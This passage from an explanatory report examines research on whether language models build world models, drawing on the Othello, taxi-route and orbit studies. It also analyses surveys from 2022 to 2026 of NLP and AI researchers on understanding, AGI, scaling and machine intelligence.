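| Errors per altered board, impossible positions | 0.06 | 2.59 (predictions left unchanged) |

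The result on impossible positions is the most impressive, because the model can't have memorised the right answers for boards that no legal game produces. In another test, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data. A new model trained on the remaining games still predicted an illegal move only 0.02% of the time. This counts against the idea that a system that learns from form alone must memorise a reply for every message.

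At first the model's internal board seemed to have a complicated format, because the simplest kind of probe got more than 20% of squares wrong. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained a simple probe to tell "my" discs from "your" discs instead of black from white, and its accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%. The model was tracking the board from the point of view of the player about to move. So a failed probe doesn't prove that a model lacks a representation, since the researchers may have trained the probe to detect the wrong categories.

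But Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the middle of the game, the model often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where its representation of the board became fully correct. It may use a shortcut when few empty squares are left. Interventions on the board representation still worked late in the game, so the model seems to combine it with other methods.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the test with seven language models, including versions of LLaMA and Mistral. They report that all seven learned the layout of the board, with up to 99% accuracy, and represented it in similar ways.

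These experiments are strong evidence that a model can build a world model from sequences of symbols and use it, but weaker evidence about language. A list of Othello moves determines exactly where every disc is, whereas a newspaper article leaves out most of the situation it describes. The Othello games were also random, so there was no intention behind any move for the model to recover. Bender and Koller had already said in 2020 that a network's internal representations may capture aspects of meaning, such as which words are similar, without being meanings, and they could say the same about the model's representation of the board.

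### Accurate directions from a wrong map

Other experiments have found models that predict well without a coherent world model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The models nearly always proposed turns that a driver could make. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map that the models' directions implied, it contained streets that don't exist, some of which would have had to pass over others. The problem also showed when the researchers forced a model off its planned route, because it often failed to find another way to the destination.

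In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested a case close to Piantadosi and Hill's example of the moon. They trained a model on simulated planetary orbits, and it learned to predict the planets' paths accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the forces on the planets. This should have been easy if the model had learned gravity from the orbits, but its predictions implied a nonsensical law of force that changed depending on which solar systems the researchers used. So the model predicted the orbits without using the gravity that produced them.

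The Othello and taxi results are compatible. Li and colleagues looked for one specific representation and tested whether changing it changed the next move. Vafa and colleagues tested whether everything a model produced was consistent with a single world, a harder test. A model could have an internal map that is right about most streets, use it most of the time and fill the gaps with shortcuts. The training data probably also matter. When Li and colleagues trained an Othello model on four-fifths of about 140,000 recorded championship games instead of 20 million random ones, it made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time, and their best probe got 9.4% of squares wrong. Championship players avoid bad moves, so their games reveal less about what the rules allow. The smaller number of games may also explain part of the difference.

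All of these models were trained for a single narrow task, so neither set of results settles what a large language model has inside it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still lists this question as open. Among the replies to the sceptics, it includes Ellie Pavlick's 2023 argument that researchers should study whether models' representations have the structure that grounding is supposed to provide, rather than rely on thought experiments alone.

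### Which parts of the dispute are about facts?

Two people watching a player piano, which produces music from a roll of punched paper, might agree about the paper, the hammers and the strings, yet one says the piano is playing a waltz and the other insists that only a pianist can play. Their dispute is verbal, because they disagree about how to use the word "play", and inspecting the piano more closely won't settle it. If they disagreed about whether the piano could continue after someone tore the paper, their dispute would be factual, and they could settle it by tearing the paper.

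The argument about text and meaning contains both kinds of dispute.

| Question | Kind of dispute | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Does a model keep track of the situation that a text describes, and use this to choose its words? | Factual | Probes and interventions |
| Does its picture of the world hold together in unfamiliar cases? | Factual | Tests such as the taxi detours |
| How many examples from outside text does it need to connect words to things? | Factual | Experiments that add a few such examples |
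| Does understanding a sentence require recovering what its speaker intended? | Mostly verbal | Agreement on a definition |
| Does a system with the right relations between concepts but no perception understand? | Mostly verbal | Agreement on a definition |

Bender and Koller's discussion of translation shows how a definition can protect a view from evidence. They consider programs that learn to translate from separate texts in two languages, with no matched examples. They say that if such programs became as accurate as ordinary translation software, they would conclude that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. This fits their definition, but it means that good translations could never count against their view. By contrast, their claim that O's replies will eventually go wrong predicts a failure that people can look for.

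Some of the disagreement over definitions disappears once people specify which kind of meaning they are discussing. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) separates *linguistic meaning*, which an expression keeps across contexts, from *speaker meaning*, which is what someone wants to communicate by using it on a particular occasion. A model might grasp what "it's cold in here" means in English but miss that the guest who says it wants the window shut. Bender and Koller deny that text alone can teach either kind, so the distinction doesn't resolve their whole dispute with Piantadosi and Hill, but it helps clarify what a particular test measures.

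Whether a model's words refer doesn't fit neatly into the table. No one could answer it with a probe, but no one can settle it just by choosing a definition either, because philosophers are trying to explain how names already work. They can test their theories against cases like Luke's.

In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2023), Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer propose that there may be several kinds of understanding, which could make the dispute over the word itself less important. People rely on concepts that let them learn from little experience and reason about causes, while language models rely on statistical patterns in more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Mitchell and Krakauer want researchers to study what each kind is good for, since the statistical kind may suit problems that require huge amounts of recorded knowledge and the human kind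 may suit new situations with few precedents. Bender and Koller could still refuse to call the statistical kind "understanding", but they and their opponents could agree on which problems it solves and where it fails.

In 2022, a researcher could have denied that text-only models can understand language because she expected them to fail at certain tasks. Another could have expected them to succeed at every task but still not considered that understanding. Both would have answered "disagree" in the survey, but only the first would have to change her answer if the models succeeded.

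## Do researchers think language models lead to AGI or superintelligence?

Many AI researchers expect AGI, but most doubt that making today's systems bigger will be enough to reach it. NLP researchers gave similar answers in 2022. Nobody appears to have published a poll of NLP researchers on superintelligence.

Whether language models understand language is a separate question from whether they lead to AGI. A researcher could think that a text-predicting program will never understand language and still expect its successors to do any office job, or think that models already understand English but expect progress to stall well short of AGI.

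### The 2022 statements on AGI and scaling

The 2022 metasurvey by Michael and colleagues included five statements about how far the field's methods could go and how much AI could change the world, which are paraphrased in the table. As before, the percentages exclude people who didn't take a side.

| Statement (paraphrased) | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Recent large-scale machine learning, such as language modelling and reinforcement learning, is a significant step toward AGI | 57% |
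| Understanding how AGI might develop, and its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% |
| Automation of work by AI could plausibly change society this century at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% |
| Decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war | 36% |
| With the computing power and data that could exist this century, scaled-up versions of established techniques will be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% |

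The statement that 57% agreed with gave reinforcement learning as an example alongside language models, so the figure doesn't measure opinion about language models alone. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions, and training makes the ones that earn high scores more likely. A researcher could have agreed with the statement because they were impressed by programs that taught themselves board games, even if they weren't impressed by chatbots.

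The first two statements had almost equal support, but not always from the same people. Among respondents who thought AGI should be a priority, 74% also saw recent work as a step toward it, compared with 37% of those who didn't. So roughly 15% of all respondents thought AGI should be a priority but didn't see recent work as a step toward it, and about another 15% saw recent work as a step toward AGI but didn't think AGI should be a priority.

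Someone can reasonably see real progress toward AGI and still think that NLP researchers have more urgent things to study, such as the harm that existing systems do. It is also reasonable to doubt the progress but want to prepare anyway. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI risk, made a similar argument in an interview with the news agency AFP. He said that AGI deserves attention even if it arrives much later than company leaders predict, just as people would do some planning if there were a chance of aliens arriving by 2030 (Barfield, 2025).

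### A step is not a sufficient method

The 57% and the 17% seem to conflict at first sight. If recent large models are a significant step toward a machine that matches people at most intellectual tasks, one might expect bigger ones to at least solve the problems of NLP.

A researcher can think that AGI will contain something like a large language model and also need parts that nobody has invented yet. Similarly, better batteries were a significant step toward electric aircraft, but nobody can build an aircraft just by making a battery bigger, because it also needs motors and a light frame, which have to be designed separately. At least about 40% of respondents must have held some version of this view about AGI, since 57% accepted the "step" statement and only 17% accepted the scaling one.

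The scaling statement was also much harder to accept. It was about practically *any* important problem, so a researcher who expected scaling to solve 95 out of 100 important problems should have disagreed. It covered only established techniques, which excluded anything invented after 2022. But it allowed all the computing power and data that could exist this century, so respondents couldn't reject it just because the models of 2022 were too small.

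Respondents could consistently reject the statement and still think scaling can produce AGI. Some NLP problems might be too hard even for people, such as translating a language that survives only in a few inscriptions, so a system could match people at most tasks and still fail at those. But most of the 83% who disagreed probably had more ordinary problems in mind.

Half of all respondents said that explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as grammar trees, will be necessary for some important problems, and 51% said the same of strong built-in assumptions designed by experts. Since 83% rejected the scaling statement and only 50% thought linguistic structure was necessary, at least about a third of respondents expected scaling to fall short for some other reason. Michael and colleagues also asked where the most influential advances of the next ten years would come from. The most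 popular answer, chosen by 33%, was better problem formulation and task design, which means choosing better tasks for systems and setting them up better.

On a related question, 72% of respondents agreed that the field focuses too much on scaling. This is a judgement about priorities, not about AGI. A researcher could expect great things from scaling and still think too many of her colleagues were working on it, particularly if only a few companies could afford the largest experiments.

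The scaling result is less vulnerable to the survey's weak sampling than the AGI result. About 95% of eligible researchers didn't respond. If the field had been evenly split on whether recent work was a step toward AGI, about 50% of non-respondents would have agreed that it was, only 7 points fewer than among respondents. An even split on the scaling statement would have required about 52% of non-respondents to agree, three times the rate among respondents. A gap that large is possible, but it would take a much stranger bias than any the team found. Respondents had guessed that 47% would agree with the scaling statement.

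### Upheaval and catastrophe

More respondents thought an upheaval on the scale of the Industrial Revolution was plausible (73%) than thought recent work was a step toward AGI (57%). Such an upheaval doesn't require AGI, because separate programs that took over translation, bookkeeping and customer service could have a huge effect on jobs even if no single program could do all three. Michael and colleagues found that 23% of respondents thought such a change was plausible but didn't think AGI should be a priority.

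Respondents could also agree with the catastrophe statement without expecting AGI. The survey paper cites work including Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* for reasons someone might worry, but a respondent could equally have been thinking of a simple program that misreads radar data and triggers a war. So the 36% figure doesn't show how many NLP researchers feared superintelligence. It may also understate serious concern, since some respondents said they would have accepted a milder comparison than nuclear war.

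Agreement was higher among women (46%) and among people who considered themselves part of an underrepresented minority in NLP (53%). Michael and colleagues suggest that these groups may be more pessimistic because existing technology has harmed them disproportionately. Of the respondents who expected NLP research to do good overall in future, 32% still thought a catastrophe plausible, compared with 60% of those who didn't expect this.

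Both results are hard to interpret mainly because people may use "plausible" differently, one for a 2% chance and another only for 30%. AI Impacts avoids this problem by asking for probabilities in its December 2024 survey, presented in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It surveyed authors at leading AI and machine-learning venues, none of them run by the ACL. As Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports, 51% of those who answered gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 26% gave at least a 25% chance. Someone summarising these answers could say that half or a quarter of respondents found the outcome plausible, depending on the threshold. The populations and outcomes differ from those of the 2022 survey, so these figures can't show what the 36% meant by "plausible".

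### Three-quarters doubt that scaling will be enough

In March 2025, AAAI published a report on the future of AI research that included a survey with 475 respondents. Of these, 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI (AAAI, 2025).

Of the respondents, 67% worked in academia and 19% in companies, according to van der Weij's LessWrong post. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* adds that 53% were in North America. The AAAI is a society for all of AI, including robotics, planning and automated logic, so the 76% doesn't measure the views of NLP researchers specifically.

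Most respondents were academics, which may have influenced the results. Few universities can afford to train the largest models, so academics have some reason to hope that new ideas will matter more than scale. Company leaders have the opposite incentive, though neither group's incentives show whether it is right. Barfield reports that many researchers regard company leaders' predictions of imminent AGI as marketing.

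The respondents' doubts were partly about method. Over 60% thought that a system with human-like reasoning would have to be at least half *symbolic*, according to The Decoder. Symbolic methods work with explicit facts and rules, such as "every lemon is a fruit", which a program can combine step by step. Nobody writes such rules into a language model, so if these respondents are right, a larger language model will not be enough on its own. In 2022, half of NLP researchers similarly thought that explicit linguistic structure was necessary. The Decoder also lists long-term planning, continuous learning and understanding the real world as things that systems at the time did badly.

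In the AAAI survey, 77% of respondents prioritized designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly, while 23% chose pursuing AGI. This is consistent with the 2022 survey, in which 58% of NLP researchers agreed that understanding AGI and its risks should be a priority, because that statement wasn't about building AGI.

Journalists changed the scaling result as they passed it on:

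- The Star's *Firms and researchers at odds over superhuman AI* (2025), a version of the AFP story, has a photo caption with the phrase "scaling up current approaches". On the website Digital Journal, the caption to the same story by Barfield has "LLMs" (large language models) instead.
- TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing* strategy describes scaling as adding more computing power and data to current models.
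- Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* concludes that the field is pursuing AGI in the wrong way.

The change to "LLMs" barely distorts the result by itself, because if scaling up all current approaches is unlikely to produce AGI, scaling up language models alone is unlikely to do so either. The Decoder's headline is more misleading because it leaves out scaling, which makes the result sound like a judgement that language models can't contribute to AGI. Gizmodo's conclusion and the apparent conflict in the 2022 results both depend on the mistaken assumption that an insufficient method can't be the right thing to work on next.

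### What counts as a "current approach"?

Besides training language models to predict text, companies now use reinforcement learning to make them better at problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and programming. They also connect models to tools, so that a model can search the web or run a program and use the result.

Suppose one of these systems eventually becomes AGI. Whether the 76% turn out to have been wrong would depend on how it got there.

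| How AGI arrives | Would "scaling is unlikely to be enough" have been wrong? |
|---|---|
| Much larger models that only predict text | Yes |
| Similar models with far more reinforcement learning | Yes, if reinforcement learning counted as a current approach in 2025 |
| Similar models with better tools and long-term memory | Unclear, because this is new engineering more than scaling |
| A method that nobody was using in 2025 | No |

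The second row is the most important one for systems like today's. Reinforcement learning wasn't new in 2025, since Michael and colleagues had cited it as an example of recent progress three years earlier. It is most naturally read as a current approach, so an AGI built mostly by adding more of it would count against the 76%. But a respondent who was thinking of ever larger text predictors could fairly say she never ruled this out. Respondents who gave the same answer may therefore disagree about which outcome would prove them wrong.

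The 76% were also judging one route to AGI, not whether anyone will ever reach it. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers by a team at University College London. According to Tech Brew (2025), 51% of respondents agreed that AI research will inevitably lead to AGI, 24% disagreed and the rest were neutral. Agreement rises to 68% if the neutral answers are left out, as Michael and colleagues did with people who wouldn't take a side.

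"Inevitably" is a strong word, so someone who thought AGI very likely but could imagine a war or a worldwide ban preventing it should have disagreed. However, the question had no deadline, so someone who expected AGI in 300 years could have agreed. An AI researcher could easily have told the London team that AGI is inevitable and the AAAI that scaling won't produce it.

### The Cybernews poll

Most of these polls did not define AGI, or defined it only loosely. The news site Cybernews defined both AGI and superintelligence in an online poll run from 1 to 9 October 2026. The 103 respondents had published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports most of the results, and Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* adds the share who thought superintelligence needs a breakthrough.

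| | AGI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training | Considerably exceeds the best human experts across a wide range of intellectual fields |
| Already exists | 22.3% | 5.9% |
| Needs a fundamental breakthrough | 52.4% | 69.6% |

Both definitions use the phrase "a wide range", where stricter ones use "essentially all". A person who uses a chatbot for contracts, code and chemistry homework might say that it already meets the first definition. The second is more demanding, but a system could still meet it by excelling in many fields, even if it did very badly in others. Under the Future of Life Institute's stricter definition, the 5.9% figure would probably have been lower.

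The figure comes from about six people, and it would have been 3% if three of them had chosen another answer. The 22.3% comes from 23 people. Even if Cybernews had drawn its respondents at random, the margin of error for the 52.4% who thought AGI needs a breakthrough would be almost 10 points, so the share in the wider population could be anywhere from 43% to 62%.

A news site recruited the respondents for an online poll, so they were not a random sample of AI researchers. The entry requirement was low because it included preprints, which authors post online without peer review. Respondents worked on subjects from AI alignment to planning and autonomous systems, so this was not a poll of NLP researchers. The poll did reach well beyond the United States, with 43.7% of respondents in Europe, 26.2% in Asia and 21.4% in North America. It took place when warnings from current and former AI company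 employees were in the news, which may have attracted people with strong opinions about where AI is heading.

Besides the 52.4% who thought AGI needs a breakthrough, 19.4% said that current methods are sufficient and 26.2% said that they may be. If AGI already exists, current methods must be sufficient to build it. But 23 people said that it exists and only 20 said that current methods are sufficient, so at least three people contradicted themselves. Perhaps they applied the definition of AGI inconsistently and had a more capable system in mind when they answered the question about methods.

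The answer options could explain the difference between the AAAI survey's 76% and the Cybernews poll's 52.4%, even if no researcher became more confident in current methods between 2025 and 2026. A researcher who puts the chance that current methods will lead to AGI at 30% would have to call it "unlikely" in the AAAI survey, but could say in the Cybernews poll that current methods may be sufficient. The AAAI question was also about scaling, while "current methods" could include new combinations of existing techniques.

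### From AGI to superintelligence

Of the Cybernews respondents, 54 thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough and 71 thought superintelligence does. So at least 17 thought superintelligence needs one but didn't say the same of AGI.

There is a good argument that superintelligence is harder to reach than AGI. A model that learns to predict human writing is learning from people, and it is easier to see how it could match them than how it could far exceed them. Reinforcement learning weakens this argument in some fields. A program can check a mathematical proof or test code, so a model can learn from the results without copying human examples and could in principle surpass the best people. It is much less clear how this would work in politics or history, where nobody can quickly test whether an answer is right.

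The usual argument that superintelligence would follow soon after AGI relies on *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system helps build a version of itself that is better at AI research, and the process repeats with little human help. Whether this would lead far beyond human ability depends on what limits AI research. A machine that can do researchers' work could speed up progress enormously if the limit is a shortage of good researchers, but it would help much less if the limit is mostly computing power and slow experiments.

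In the Cybernews poll, 27 people (26.2%) said that recursive self-improvement already exists, while 23 said that AGI does. So at least four people thought that AI can already improve itself recursively without being AGI. They don't seem to expect AGI to come first and then improve itself into superintelligence.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, polled people who work on national security. In IST's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, Mariami Tkeshelashvili reports that most respondents expected AGI-like systems within a few years and superintelligence soon afterwards. This is useful evidence about what policymakers may be preparing for, but security officials have no special knowledge of whether AGI would lead to superintelligence.

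The closest evidence on NLP researchers' views is indirect. A superintelligent system should be able to solve practically any important NLP problem, so respondents who believed in 2022 that scaled-up versions of existing techniques could become superintelligent this century should also have agreed with the scaling statement. Only 17% did, so roughly 17% at most held this belief. The true share was probably lower, because solving every NLP problem is a more modest achievement than building superintelligence.

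The limit applies only to the direct route. A respondent could have thought that existing techniques would produce an AI system good at AI research, which would then invent the methods that lead to superintelligence. She might have rejected the scaling statement because the final system would use new techniques, yet still believed that language models lead to superintelligence.

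## Do researchers call current language models intelligent, and have views moved since 2022?

In the Copenhagen survey, which Højer and colleagues ran from November 2024 to January 2025, 29% of respondents agreed that current systems based on large language models were intelligent. For future systems built on similar technology, the figure was 40%. It is unclear whether opinions have changed since 2022, because nobody appears to have asked the same kind of people the same questions twice.

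### Current systems and future ones

The team asked 303 respondents from NLP and several other fields two main questions, with four answer options and no midpoint.

| | Strongly agree | Agree | Disagree | Strongly disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current systems are intelligent | 3% | 27% | 40% | 31% |
| Future systems based on similar technology will be | 7% | 33% | 44% | 16% |

(Rounding explains why the first two figures add up to 30% and not 29%.)

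"Current" meant the chatbots of late 2024, so the first row doesn't cover the models people use in 2026. Strong disagreement differs most between the rows, falling by about half, while total agreement rises by only 11 points. Højer and colleagues suggest that some respondents may have been unwilling to commit to a prediction. That seems likely, since it is easier to be certain about a chatbot you have used than about one that doesn't exist yet.

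The 40% is also hard to interpret because the question began, "If current LLM-based systems do not satisfy your criteria for intelligence". People who thought current systems were already intelligent had no obvious way to answer. Since 291 people answered, most of this group must have chosen an answer anyway. If nearly all of this group agreed, only about one in seven of those who denied that current systems were intelligent expected similar technology to become intelligent.

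Respondents also ticked which items on a list they would call intelligent. Almost everyone ticked human adults. Chatbots based on language models got fewer ticks than ants but more than amoebas and the other artificial systems, such as self-driving cars and chess programs. The ranking counts how many people ticked each item, so it doesn't show that respondents thought ants were more intelligent than chatbots. Someone who associates intelligence with coping in a physical environment could tick "ants" without thinking that ants are good at much else.

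The way the team advertised the survey may have affected who answered. In *Survey*, an invitation to the Neural Ensemble mailing list, Heinrich (2024) asked what researchers "even mean" by intelligence and whether it applies to ChatGPT. He wrote that papers rarely define the term, so researchers often talk past each other. This probably appealed to people who already thought their colleagues used the word too loosely, and they may be more sceptical than average. But people who hope to build intelligent machines also had a reason to respond, so the direction of any bias is unclear. Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues later extended the deadline from 18 December to 14 January on the project's web page, *Perspectives on Intelligence*.

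### What respondents thought intelligence requires

The survey listed 13 possible criteria for intelligence. Respondents ticked those relevant to their own use of the word, and later ticked those that current systems lacked.

| Criterion | Relevant to intelligence | Lacking in current systems |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 86% | 54% |
| Adaptability | 83% | 55% |
| Reasoning | 83% | 59% |
| Knowledge acquisition | 79% | 44% |
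| Problem solving in a familiar domain | 74% | 32% |
| Planning | 70% | 58% |
| Perception | 63% | 47% |
| Language understanding | 57% | 36% |
| Creativity | 56% | 50% |
| Goal achievement | 55% | 32% |
| Interaction with an environment | 45% | 43% |
| Consciousness | 35% | 63% |
| Embodiment | 23% | 53% |

Two of the top three criteria, generalization and adaptability, may really be one. Højer and colleagues defined generalization for respondents as "successfully handling new types of data and situations" and adaptability as making sense of new environments or handling novel tasks. These definitions are very similar, and people who ticked one criterion tended to tick the other. The correlation was 0.45, where 0 means no connection and 1 means that everyone ticked both or neither, and it was the strongest between any two of the ten defined criteria. Reasoning, defined as logical inference,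 had no strong link to either.

The table helps explain why only 29% called the systems intelligent. For each of the top three criteria, more than half of respondents thought the systems lacked it, whereas only about a third thought they lacked problem solving in a familiar domain. A chatbot that can write a standard cover letter but does poorly when the job is unusual would fit this pattern. Most respondents would say that its trouble with the unusual job matters more in judging whether it is intelligent.

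When asked which existing tests measure intelligence, 62% of respondents said none do. Of the tests, generalization tests, in which the test material differs from what the system saw in training, had the most support, at 37%. Exams written for human professionals, IQ tests and the Turing test (in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation) all had less.

But respondents may not have shared a concept of intelligence, despite their high agreement on criteria. One respondent, who finds the idea of ranking people by intelligence abhorrent, complained that the form required at least one tick and said they had chosen some "under duress". Others objected that each criterion is a matter of degree. Two people can also both tick "reasoning" when one means getting the right answer to a logic puzzle and the other means getting it by valid steps. Højer and colleagues acknowledge that respondents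 may have understood the criteria differently, including the criteria that came with a definition.

### Fields, career stages and research goals

Computational linguists were the most sceptical group, with only about 14% agreeing that current systems were intelligent. Among cognitive scientists and computational social scientists, about 45% of each group agreed. Human-computer interaction was the only field where a majority agreed, at about 60%, but this group had just eight members.

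About 73% of respondents who gave "artificial intelligence" as their field did not agree, compared with 71% of all respondents. This group was therefore close to average, although Højer and colleagues describe it as especially sceptical and find its scepticism surprising.

The paper doesn't give a figure for NLP researchers, who were a separate category from computational linguists, but its ranking of the fields implies a range. If the "AI" and computational linguistics groups were the only groups more sceptical than NLP researchers, and the cognitive and social scientists were the most positive after the eight people in human-computer interaction, then between about 27% and 45% of NLP researchers called current systems intelligent. The figure is probably towards the lower end, because NLP was one of the largest groups and the overall figure was 29%.

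The differences by career stage look even larger. Højer and colleagues report that about 56% of students and 48% of postdocs agreed that current systems were intelligent, compared with about 23% of senior researchers.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the overall 29% unless few students and postdocs took part. Suppose that everyone else, including junior faculty, agreed at the senior rate of 23%. If *s* is the share of respondents who were students, and there were no postdocs, then:

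23 + *s* × (56 − 23) = 29, so *s* ≈ 18%

If they were all postdocs instead, the share would be:

23 + *s* × (48 − 23) = 29, so *s* = 24%

On this assumption, students and postdocs together made up at most about a quarter of respondents, or roughly 73 people. That is possible, but low for a poll in which 240 of 303 people worked or studied at universities. If instead 20% of respondents were students, 20% were postdocs and 40% were senior researchers, these groups alone would bring overall agreement to 30%, even if none of the remaining 20% agreed. So either few early-career researchers responded or at least one of the published percentages is wrong. The team has put the responses online, and a count by career stage would show which.

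The gap between career stages had a p-value of 0.033, meaning that if career stage made no difference, random variation would produce a gap at least this large about 3% of the time. This is modest evidence, particularly since the team tested many groupings and some were likely to produce a low p-value by luck. There is reason to suspect that younger researchers were less sceptical, but the 56% is too uncertain to quote as an established figure.

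Opinions about future systems did not differ significantly between career stages, and the choice of criteria for intelligence did not differ much either. If the gap in opinions about current systems is real, it is probably not because students define intelligence more loosely, at least as far as a checklist can capture their definitions.

Research goals were also related to the answers. Respondents could choose more than one:

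- 72.5% wanted to add to scientific knowledge
- 58.1% wanted to create practically useful technology
- 21.8% wanted to document or critique how technology interacts with society
- 16.2% wanted to create technology that met their own notion of intelligence

The last group, about 48 people, was more likely than others to call both current and future systems intelligent. People who studied technology and society were more likely to strongly disagree. Both associations were fairly weak (0.21 and 0.25 for current systems, on a scale from 0 to 1).

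The direction of causation is unclear. Someone who sees signs of intelligence in chatbots has more reason to spend a career trying to build intelligent machines, but having spent a career on it also gives someone more reason to see signs of success. The groups chose similar criteria, so here too different definitions are not the obvious explanation.

### Have views on understanding shifted?

Højer and colleagues claim that views have changed since 2022, when survey respondents split evenly on whether a text-only model could understand language. They base this on their survey, in which only 36% of respondents selected language understanding as something current systems lacked.

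Sampling error alone can't explain the drop from 49% who denied this in 2022 to 36%, but the two figures measure different things. The margin of error for the difference is about 8 points if we treat both groups as random samples.

| | 2022 metasurvey | Copenhagen survey |
|---|---|---|
| What the question was about | Some text-only model that could exist, given enough data and computing power | Current systems, such as ChatGPT |
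| How a sceptic answered | By disagreeing with a statement | By ticking a box |
| Meaning of "understanding" | "Some non-trivial sense" | The respondent's own definition |
| Who answered | NLP researchers with at least two recent ACL papers | Researchers from many fields |
| Sceptical answers | 49% | 36% |

The tick-box is the biggest problem in comparing the two surveys. In 2022, respondents had to choose a side or explicitly decline to. In the Copenhagen survey, an empty box could mean that the respondent thought ChatGPT understood language, wasn't sure, thought the criterion was unimportant or was in a hurry.

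The form defined embodiment as "being situated in a physical environment", which ChatGPT plainly isn't, yet 47% of respondents did not tick it as something ChatGPT lacks. Few of them can have believed that ChatGPT has a body, so most probably left the box empty because they didn't consider a body relevant to intelligence.

If people who thought the systems lacked understanding were just as likely to leave that box empty, only 53% of them would have ticked it, and the true share of sceptics would be 36 / 0.53, or about 68%. This is probably too high, because more than twice as many respondents considered understanding relevant to intelligence as considered embodiment relevant, so the sceptics were less likely to skip the box. But the true split would be even, as in 2022, if only 28% of the sceptics left the box empty (36 / 0.72 = 50). The 36% is therefore compatible with a large fall in scepticism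 since 2022, no change, or a rise.

Højer and colleagues give a reason to doubt their own conclusion. For most criteria, more people ticked "relevant" than "lacking", and they take this to mean that researchers hesitate to state definitively what current systems can't do. If so, the 36% includes only the sceptics who were confident enough to commit themselves. (The same reluctance would mean that more than 59% doubted the systems' reasoning.)

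The comparison also depends on which 2022 statement is used. By late 2024, ChatGPT could process images as well as text, so the statement about models that learn from more than text is arguably a better match. In 2022, 33% rejected that statement, which is close to 36%.

One difference between the questions supports the claim that views have shifted. It is easier to say that today's chatbots lack understanding than that no text-only model could ever have it, so the Copenhagen question should have attracted more sceptics than the 2022 statement. Respondents' locations may also support the claim. Most Copenhagen respondents worked in North-Western Europe or North America. Europeans were much more sceptical than Americans in 2022, so if they made up a larger share of the Copenhagen sample, the proportion of sceptics should have been higher still. However, the Copenhagen respondents included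 neuroscientists and others who may never have shared NLP researchers' doubts.

Respondents may also have interpreted the word "understanding" differently. In NLP, "natural language understanding" refers to a family of tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and the term appears in the titles of some well-known benchmarks. *NLP Meets the World* (2025), a paper on how the field communicates with journalists, notes that such terms have a long history in NLP and that researchers don't take some of them to refer to thinking. A respondent who took "language understanding" to mean doing well at these tasks could leave the box empty and still deny that ChatGPT grasps what anyone means.

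Opinions on intelligence may not have shifted even if opinions on understanding did. In the later survey, 71% of respondents denied that current systems were intelligent, but only 36% selected understanding as something those systems lacked. So at least about 35% denied intelligence without selecting understanding. The 2022 poll didn't ask whether existing models were intelligent, so there is no earlier figure to compare with the 29%.

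### No repeat of the 2022 poll

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2022 metasurvey, and nobody seems to have polled NLP researchers in 2025 or 2026 specifically on whether language models understand, reason or have world models. The Copenhagen survey comes closest, but it covers a wider population and has no question about world models. Without comparable polls there is no clear trend, and claims that the field has moved toward or away from the view that models understand language are guesses.

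*NLP Meets the World* offers evidence that the disagreement continued. It notes that not all NLP researchers accept that a language model must understand in order to predict. The paper cites published work, not a poll, so it doesn't show whether the doubters are half of the field or a tenth.

A good repeat of the 2022 survey would put the same statements, word for word, to researchers who met the same two-paper requirement. Even then, the average answer could change without any researcher from 2022 changing their mind, if many people had joined the field because ChatGPT impressed them. To separate the effect of newcomers from changes of opinion, a survey team would need to ask people how long they had worked in NLP, or follow the same individuals over time.

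### Is making machines intelligent the field's purpose?

Only 16.2% of Copenhagen respondents wanted to create intelligent technology. A few months before that survey, NLP researchers had argued in public about whether this should be one of their aims. Emily Bender, who co-wrote the octopus thought experiment, said in her ACL presidential address in Bangkok, *ACL Is Not an AI Conference* (Bender, 2024), that language processing may be a prerequisite for AI, but that this doesn't make AI the field's only goal. She listed other research questions, such as how languages differ and how to build tools for transcription or translation.

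Bender argued that trying to prove a machine intelligent distorts research by encouraging people to misuse benchmarks, to build datasets so large that no clean test material remains outside them, and to demand comparisons with commercial models whose workings are secret. She also said that reviewers dismiss papers that don't use large language models or that study one language in careful detail. As examples of work unrelated to AI, she named eight papers from that year's conference, including one on Thai discourse and one that built a collection of parallel texts in French and Zarma, a West African language.

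Yoav Goldberg, an NLP researcher, replied the same day in *ACL is not an AI Conference (?)* (Goldberg, 2024). He agreed with her title and said that caring about AI wasn't why he had entered the field. But he called her picture of AI a straw man because it included beliefs like the idea that humans are destined to merge with machines. Few academic AI researchers work on that, and by such a definition even the main machine-learning conferences wouldn't count as AI conferences.

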